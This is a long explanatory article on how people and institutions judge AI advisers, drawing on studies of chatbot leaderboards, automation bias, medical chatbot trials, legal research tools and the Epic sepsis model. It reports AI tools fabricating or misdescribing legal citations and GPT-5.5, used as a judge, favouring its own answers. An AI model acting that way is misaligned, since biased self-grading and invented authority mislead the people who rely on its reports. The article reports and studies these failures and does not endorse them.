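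Hays and colleagues write that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as a credible sign of quality. Companies clearly care about them, or Meta would have had little reason to test 27 versions, but it is less clear that consumers do. In the first week of September 2026, seven of the top ten models for chat came from Anthropic, two from Meta and none from OpenAI. Yet in Zou's survey three months earlier, ChatGPT was by far the most common main assistant, and few people mainly used Claude or Meta AI.

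These figures don't rule out an effect from the ranking. Claude might have had even fewer users without its high position, and a ranking can reach people who never look at it, through news stories or colleagues who do. But any effect is much weaker than whatever keeps people with ChatGPT, and British users said they chose a tool mostly because of price, familiarity and defaults. Developers may respond more to rankings, since they can often switch models by changing a few lines of code.

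Near-ties at the top of the leaderboard offer a way to test whether rank itself attracts users. When two models are only a few points apart, luck largely decides which one comes first. If the first then gains many more users than the second, its rank is the likely cause, because voters liked the two almost equally.

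## Patients and doctors with medical chatbots: good test scores, missed errors

Arena's voters may prefer a well-written wrong answer to a correct one. Medical exams avoid this problem because they have an answer key, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' scores on licensing exams as nearly perfect. But those scores don't measure how well a model helps a patient. An exam question supplies every fact the model needs, and nobody has to act on the answer, while a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and whether to believe the reply.

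People often fail to notice that a machine is wrong, even with the evidence in front of them. Psychologists studied this failure, called automation bias, in cockpits long before chatbots were common.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the method. Half of the students flew by their instruments alone, and the other half also had a computer that prompted them to act. The researchers told all the students that the instruments were completely reliable, and told those with the computer that it was very good but could be wrong.

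When the instruments showed a problem but the computer gave no prompt, students with the computer missed 41% of the problems, while students without it missed 3%. When the computer prompted an action that the instruments contradicted, students followed the prompt about 65% of the time. Reading the instruments would have prevented both kinds of error.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

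Skitka and her colleagues suggested several causes. People like to avoid the effort of checking. They also tend to work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and may defer to a machine they think is smarter than they are. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), gave attention a larger role. People check automated systems less when other tasks compete for their attention, and they may look at a reading that contradicts the system without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

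Later research with health professionals fits the idea that people defer to save effort. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The evidence that people defer more to advice because it comes from a machine is weaker. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate regardless of its label, so much of what looks like trust in machines may be trust in advice from any source.

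### A trial of chatbots with the public

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that fit.

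The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot without knowing whether it ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

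| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model named one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Relevant conditions each participant named, on average (95% range) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | |

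On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The results for the level of care were less negative. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, and no chatbot group differed measurably from the control group. Bean and colleagues say in their summary that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming the condition, but not for choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient.

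How well the models did on their own was also a poor guide to choosing between them. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points at choosing the level of care, yet users of either did about as well as people with no chatbot. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions on its own. In conversations with users, Command R+ named a condition most often, although its lead could be due to chance. Its users still named the fewest conditions.

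### Where the conversations broke down

Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. When given the whole scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation they did so only about 69% of the time. The researchers closely read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

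Even more was lost between the model's answer and the participant's. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but the difference between the messages was important. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began. Patients often don't know which details matter, and drawing them out is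 a large part of a doctor's skill.

### Why the exam score is a poor guide

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same ten conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well users did in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded in the matching scenario.

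The trial tested too few models, only three, to show whether models with higher exam scores generally help their users more. A model that failed the exam would probably be a bad adviser, but most leading models now pass easily, so the score does little to distinguish them. The exam also doesn't test whether a model asks about a missing symptom or makes the one urgent possibility stand out in a list.

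Tests with simulated patients did not reliably predict how real people would do. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it succeeded and failed on different scenarios. Simulations can still expose weaknesses. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that ordinary conversation changed the accuracy of six models by no more than 6 points, but all six did markedly worse when the simulated patient was attached to a particular explanation. A patient who arrives with a firm theory may therefore get worse advice than the model's exam score suggests.

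The models in the Oxford trial are now about two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness, with no pain and no reason to be frightened, which could have made them less careful or more clear-headed than real patients. The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for today's chatbots, but the finding that testing a model alone can miss most of what goes wrong is more likely to hold.

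### Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they should find it easier to spot a bad answer. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

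Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

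Three doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received which suggestions. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with unaltered suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the share of correct first choices on the flawed cases fell by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. Most of the diagnoses were still right, so the doctors were not following the advice blindly, but it made them much less accurate even though they were free to ignore it.

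Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results show that training did not fully protect them, though it may still have helped. No doctors worked without AI suggestions, so the trial can't show whether the flawed suggestions were worse than none. Users might also soon stop using a product that was wrong in half of all cases, if they noticed the errors.

### How much experience helps

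Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

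| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy, so a hospital that watched them work with an accurate product could not have told which of them would catch a mistake. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

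Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, report a more hopeful result. When 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy. The researchers interpret this as resilience, but without AI the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much.

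Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right. This is better evidence that experience helps, although the difference could partly reflect knowledge, since someone who can't recognise the disease would miss it even without a wrong suggestion from the AI. More doctors showed this pattern when they saw the AI's suggestion and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, but the order made no measurable difference to final accuracy.

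Wrong AI advice misled people without medical training more when it came with a fluent explanation. Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without such training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of the twelve images each person saw. When it gave only its prediction and its confidence, a right answer raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.6. With a fluent explanation written by a language model, a right answer raised accuracy by 13.4 points and a wrong one lowered it by 21.1.

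On average, people still did better with the explanation, because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same size for AIs of any accuracy, explanations would help when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time and do harm below that. But people who need the explanation can't tell whether their AI is accurate enough. Xu told Columbia DBMI in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence.

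### Good advice that doctors ignored

Doctors also reject advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not measurably improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who used conventional resources. Some doctors may have ignored good suggestions, and others may have asked poor questions. Doctors have done better with AI in some later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis, but doctors working with it were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

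Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of mistake. They gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing those from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites passages from them. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

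When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor adopted its answer in 110 cases and did not in 61. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor gave up the correct answer in 17 cases and kept it in 31. These doctors therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice. Based on the published counts, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by adopting all its answers. Adopting all the answers of a less accurate system could have made their own answers worse.

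Whether the doctors followed CORA's advice was strongly linked to whether they thought the cited passages supported it. When CORA was wrong and they saw no support for its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a passage supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not deliberately vary the citations, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more convincing for other reasons. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating citations as a sign of quality in tools for doctors such as OpenEvidence.

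A system can also withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians' treatment decisions were right 50% of the time with an inaccurate AI and 55% when the AI could abstain, which was still slightly less often than without any AI. But when it abstained, they more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. Some may have taken the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the students in the flight simulator seem to have done.

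### How a poor adviser keeps its reputation

An AI adviser that is seldom wrong does little harm even if its users miss most of its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI that was wrong in 120 of them. Their final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 cases. In 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the AI, so they replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one in only 12 cases (0.2% of the total).

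Users of a less accurate AI would meet more errors but might not notice many more. The pathologists departed from the wrong prediction in 27 of the 120 cases, or about one in five. If users of any adviser notice one error in five, an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time will seem wrong 2% of the time, and one that is wrong 15% of the time will seem wrong 3% of the time. By the formula used earlier, users would need about 3,800 answers from each adviser to tell the two advisers apart, compared with about 680 if they learned of every error.

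If the weaker adviser is also more persuasive, more experience with it may not help people choose. If users notice only one in ten of its errors, it will seem to be wrong 1.5% of the time and look like the better of the two, however long they use it.

Users can also blame an adviser for errors it did not make. Chanda and colleagues never told the doctors whether CORA's answers were right. Doctors rightly kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong in 31 cases, but failed to adopt CORA's correct answer in 61. A doctor who judged CORA by how often it seemed wrong would have counted many of its correct answers against it.

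In the Oxford trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical questions, even though they had been worse at naming a relevant condition.

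## Lawyers and doctors buying specialist tools: claims against independent tests

Lawyers and doctors can also get AI tools made for their professions. Many search sources the profession already trusts, such as a publisher's collection of court decisions or a leading medical journal, and their makers present those sources as a reason to believe the answers. But a tool can give a wrong answer even when its sources are excellent, so buyers also need evidence about the accuracy of the answers.

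LexisNexis and Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, have long dominated legal research in the US. Both launched AI research assistants in late 2023, after a New York lawyer had faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, or hallucinated. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) quotes LexisNexis as promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" and Thomson Reuters as saying it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

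The claims rested on a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a library for documents relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Because the model isn't relying only on its training, it should be less likely to invent a case, but it can still choose the wrong case or misinterpret the right one.

### The Stanford test

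Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, asked the companies' tools 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not pick them based on how the tools performed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption.

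The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. LexisNexis used a narrower definition, under which a citation was "hallucination-free" if its link worked. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by another judge. The citation met the company's definition because the link worked, but the answer was wrong.

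In the table of results, an answer counts as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or cited no authority. The last column excludes incomplete answers and is calculated from the other two columns.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
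| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but a buyer who compared only their hallucination rates would have thought them equally good. The 16-point gap in hallucination rates between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 8 points.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, the general model in the test, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The legal tools did better, but GPT-4 had to answer from memory, and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. A lawyer can therefore learn little from the comparison about a chatbot that can search the web.

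### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's assistant. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on the company's practical guides and articles. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that critics called this unfair. One of them, Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker, gave Westlaw's assistant a question from the study that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Westlaw's assistant corrected the error, which Ask Practical Law AI had accepted. Thomson Reuters said that Westlaw's assistant was "the right tool for this work".

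The company then gave the researchers access. Westlaw's assistant got twice as many questions right as Practical Law but hallucinated nearly twice as often. Lambert was right that it was the fairer product to test, but its success on his one question poorly predicted its performance on the researchers' 202 questions.

LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly, and that it had released a better version in late April. Thomson Reuters later gave an internal error rate of 10%, which *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says was the first such figure it had provided. Both sides' numbers could be right, because the Stanford researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and say in the 2025 journal version of *Hallucination-Free?* that they were not estimating how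 often the tools fail in everyday use. Thomson Reuters did not explain how it had built its own test, so outsiders cannot tell how hard its questions were. Even a 10% error rate is high for a product that the company had advertised as avoiding hallucinations.

The 2024 rates are no basis for buying a tool today, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with them because the products have changed. The rates are still a fair test of the claims the companies made at the time.

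### Newer tests and missing companies

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (March 2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested a newer feature, advertised by both companies, that compares the law in all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business. Their answer key was a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling.

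Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. They failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's found 91% of the laws in the survey, but half of those it reported were not there. Lexis+ AI reported fewer false ones but missed 71% of the real ones. The error counts for Westlaw's tool imply that the right answer was "no" about 60% of the time, so a lawyer who answered "no" to everything would have done about as well as either product. (The paper gives a score of 50% for always answering "yes", which does not fit those counts.)

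The researchers' own tool scored 83%, and 92% after they corrected the answer key, which had missed some laws. They made those corrections by checking their own tool's apparent mistakes, so only the 83% can be compared with the commercial tools' scores. They had to shorten the background to each question for Westlaw, which accepts only 300 characters, though its customers face the same limit.

Daniel Ho of Stanford co-authored this test, the 2024 test and the paper by Guha and colleagues. Much of the critical evidence on these two companies therefore comes from one research group, and would be stronger if others had repeated the tests.

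Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran two studies in 2025 with questions from large law firms. It invited the tools' makers to take part and let them withdraw before publication.

| Company | February 2025: seven tasks, such as summarising documents | October 2025: legal research |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Four tasks | Did not take part |
| LexisNexis | Withdrew | Did not take part |
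| vLex | Five tasks, withdrew from a sixth | Agreed, then withdrew |
| Harvey | Six tasks, withdrew from the seventh | Not in the report |
| Vecflow | Five tasks | Not in the report |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage | Not in the report | Took part |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Not in the report | Took part |

In February, LexisNexis said the timing had not worked because it had just upgraded its product (Legal IT Insider, *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*). In October, vLex said the study was not designed for tools like its own, while Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis gave no reason (Legal Tech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). These explanations may be true, but Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part and then did not want its results published. If companies with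 poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores make the market look better than it is.

The February study found differences between tools large enough to guide a purchase. On questions about a document, Harvey's assistant scored 95% and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel 90%, while the other two tools scored 73% and 74%. CoCounsel was better than Harvey at summaries. Human lawyers beat both tools that took part in redlining (marking changes to a contract) by 15 points or more.

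Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found specialist legal research tools about as accurate as ChatGPT. On about 200 questions, ChatGPT scored 80% and the three legal tools scored between 78% and 81%. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT could search the web, unlike GPT-4 in the Stanford test. The legal tools scored 6 points higher on average for citing relevant and valid sources, which matters to a lawyer who has to defend the answer in court. Neither study shows whether Westlaw or Lexis+ AI is better at research.

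Some of the companies Vals AI tested also pay it as customers, so it is not fully independent. But it published a tie between ChatGPT and the specialist tools, a result that would not help companies sell legal software.

Independent tests are also scarce. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, found only a few evaluations of legal AI. They covered different tasks, and each tested particular products at one point in time.

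Companies have begun to fill the gap by testing their own products. In August 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) described how experienced attorneys had reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks. Thomson Reuters, which makes CoCounsel, designed the test, and Alexander is its vice president for the product's reliability. The tasks may well be more realistic than an academic's questions, but a company that picks the tasks can pick ones its product does well. Guha and colleagues give the example of Paxton AI, which announced "94%+ accuracy on Stanford Hallucination Benchmark" after using a test so easy that a program that only counts words gets nearly everything right.

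### How law firms choose

Many law firms adopted AI before anyone had tested the main research tools. At least 41 of the 100 largest American firms had begun to use some form of it by January 2024, according to Magesh and colleagues, whose study was the first systematic test of those tools. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also had an advantage unrelated to accuracy, because they placed their assistants prominently on research platforms that lawyers already used.

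A firm can run a pilot in which its lawyers try several products side by side. Vals AI says this is the only way for buyers to judge differences in quality, but that few firms besides the largest can afford it and lawyers are starting to suffer from "pilot-fatigue". Vals AI sells the alternative, so it has reason to stress the problem, but pilots do take a lot of work. By the formula used earlier, a firm would need about 110 checked answers from each of two tools to tell a 17% hallucination rate from a 33% one. At ten minutes an answer, checking them would take one lawyer about a week. Telling an 81% accurate tool from a 78% one would take about 2,800 answers from each, or more than 900 hours of checking.

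Guha and colleagues argue that law firms will keep their test results private because finding a better tool gives a firm an advantage over its rivals. They base this on firms' incentives, not on a survey of what firms do. They also think that few buyers in the legal sector can assess a company's performance figures, unlike in medicine, where hospitals have advanced IT departments. If they are right, each firm has to repeat tests that others have already run, and small firms have to rely on the word of the supplier or a colleague.

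Some firms do check that the tools work. Nikki Shaver runs Legaltech Hub, which helped to organise the February study. Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* quotes her as saying that firms were "doing a ton of work to validate that these actually worked" before they could consider what a product might be useful for.

Lawyers have to protect clients' confidences, so a firm may reasonably exclude a product whose terms do not protect client data, however accurate it is. Bar associations in California, New York and Florida have issued guidance on using AI ethically. Good terms are a reason to consider a product, but they are not evidence that its answers are right.

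### OpenEvidence and the medical journals

American doctors can often use specialist AI tools without buying them. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that answers clinical questions with citations to medical research, is free for verified clinicians and makes its money from advertising. Sacra, an investment research firm, says free access has helped the product bypass hospitals' lengthy process for buying software. Individual doctors therefore choose the tool themselves, and they can't use price to judge its quality.

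OpenEvidence reports about 18 million consultations by American clinicians in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. It also claims that most practising doctors in the US use it every day. On its record day in March 2026, it handled one million consultations. The US has roughly a million practising doctors, so if more than half used it that day, they averaged fewer than two consultations each, even before subtracting those by nurses and other staff. The claim is possible, but only if few doctors use it heavily.

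OpenEvidence signed agreements with the New England Journal of Medicine in February 2025 and the JAMA Network in June, according to Sacra's *OpenEvidence's licensed journal moat*. Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine* reports that the JAMA agreement covers the full text of 13 journals. In March 2026, the publisher Wiley added more than 400 journals and the Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments. Wiley also took a stake in the company, so it gains financially if doctors use the product.

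In OpenEvidence's announcement of the first of these agreements, its chief executive said that the journal "publishes the most trusted medical evidence in the world". That may be true of the journal's articles, but its editors and reviewers do not check the answers that OpenEvidence writes from them. According to EMARKETER, the company has also said that its product does not hallucinate and won't answer without concrete evidence. The legal publishers made similar claims in 2023.

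OpenEvidence also treats its popularity as proof of quality. In a press release, the company argues that doctors can tell "within a handful of queries" whether an AI is good enough and that they do not return to tools that fail them. But a tool that is wrong one time in five has a 33% chance of answering five questions without a mistake, and one that is wrong one time in ten has a 59% chance. Many doctors would therefore see no mistakes from either tool, even if they noticed every error. The trials described earlier found that doctors often miss errors.

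### Two tests with opposite winners

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, and compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all of which could search the web. In each comparison, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw two answers to the same question without being told which products they came from. The study collected 1,156 comparisons from 149 doctors. Two thirds of the doctors were assigned to see the answers without citations, which could have identified the products.

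The table shows how often doctors preferred each product's answer minus how often they preferred the other one, in the comparisons without citations.

| Product | More accurate | More useful for care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +25 points | +30 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −2 | −14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2 | +4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21 | −19 |

OpenEvidence's lead is too large to be due to chance, although many answers were about equally good. On accuracy, doctors preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15% and called the rest about equal. Longer answers tended to get better marks for accuracy, which hurt GPT-5.5 because its answers were usually shorter. OpenEvidence, Claude and Gemini wrote answers of similar length, so length does not explain why OpenEvidence beat the other two.

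OpenEvidence ran the survey, following a plan agreed with outside researchers. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and just over 1% completed the evaluation. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised its style. OpenEvidence also came out ahead among doctors without accounts, but by a smaller margin. The researchers decided in advance how to analyse the results, and published the questions, answers and ratings so others can check the work.

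The doctors gave opinions rather than marking answers against a key. They typically took about two minutes to compare a pair of answers on five qualities, which left little time to look anything up, so the test could have missed errors that sounded right to a specialist. Doctors who judged the same pair often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect, they scored between 23 and 38 on four of the qualities and 9 on which answer was easier to verify. This disagreement makes the results noisier without favouring any one product.

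An earlier study came to the opposite conclusion. Feng and colleagues say that its 12 clinicians, all at one institution, scored answers one at a time and rated general models above specialist tools, including OpenEvidence, on several qualities. Its questions came from an institution's ChatGPT service. In each study, clinicians had originally put the questions to the kind of product that won.

Doctors may send different questions to different tools, and each tool may be better at the kind it usually gets. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, an outside set. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy there, but by 14 points instead of 25. The source of the questions may explain some of its lead, but probably not all. A doctor choosing between the products would benefit from checking which set is more like the questions they ask.

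To save money, a hospital or law firm might have an AI mark the answers. When Feng and colleagues gave the three general models the same comparisons, the models mostly agreed with the doctors on the best product but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the doctors'.

### What a trusted library adds

A publisher's reputation for choosing and checking documents is not evidence that its AI research tool can find the right document and describe it correctly. Magesh and colleagues looked for what caused each tool's hallucinations, and sometimes found more than one cause for the same hallucination. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found relevant cases but misdescribed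 them. In several cases it reported the opposite of what the court had held, and it once stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which a state court has no power to do.

Thomson Reuters has since given its name to an AI model. In July 2026, Hron and Schwarz, who both work for the company, announced the model, called Thomson, in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (2026). They explained its strong test results by saying "it knows the work". The results may be sound, but lawyers who trust Westlaw's database have no experience with Thomson to judge it by.

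Even so, there are good reasons to prefer a specialist tool. It can search material that a general chatbot cannot reach, including the full text of articles for which other tools may see only the abstract. The independent tests are consistent with this, since legal tools did better than ChatGPT on sources, and OpenEvidence had its largest lead, 39 points, on source quality. Specialist tools may also avoid the crudest errors. Afane and colleagues count more than 400 court cases worldwide involving citations or laws that AI had made up, most of them from consumer chatbots. But chatbots have far more users, and a judge can spot a nonexistent case more easily than a misdescribed one.

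An established publisher has a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason to be careful, but only if customers find out about its errors. Lawyers are better placed than most customers to find out, because opponents and judges read their citations. American professional rules require lawyers to be competent and to supervise any help they use, so they remain responsible for the work even when they buy a tool from a known publisher.

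Links make it easier to check an answer, but somebody still has to read the sources. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The defender says the answer sounds reasonable and cites a real case, but the assistant's claim does not appear in that case.

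## Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model: buying from the existing supplier

The Epic sepsis model scans hospital patients' records and warns staff when someone seems likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Nobody asks it questions, but it is an adviser because doctors and nurses use its warnings to decide whom to examine and treat. It is a well-documented case in which institutions relied on the supplier's claims when adopting an AI adviser. Hundreds of American hospitals got it from the company that already supplied their records software, much as many lawyers got AI assistants on research platforms they already used.

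### An alarm inside the records system

Epic Systems released the first version of the model in 2018. That version used logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and turns the weighted total into an estimate of risk. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it as new information enters the record. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts staff.

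Hospitals had good reason to want a sepsis alarm, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. The case for choosing Epic's model was weaker. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but 2 Minute Medicine's *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* reports that hospitals adopted it without any independent validation.

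Researchers who later tested the model at the University of Michigan attributed its spread to "ease of integration within the EHR [electronic health record] and loose federal regulations", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Integration is useful because the model can read data already in the record and show its warnings on screens that staff already use. But it is not evidence that the warnings are right, and Epic was selling the model as well as offering it as the default. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, argued that Epic's models need more scrutiny because Epic also controls how other developers' models reach its customers.

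### The test at Michigan

In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at Michigan published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model, meaning a test by someone other than the maker on cases the maker did not choose. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays.

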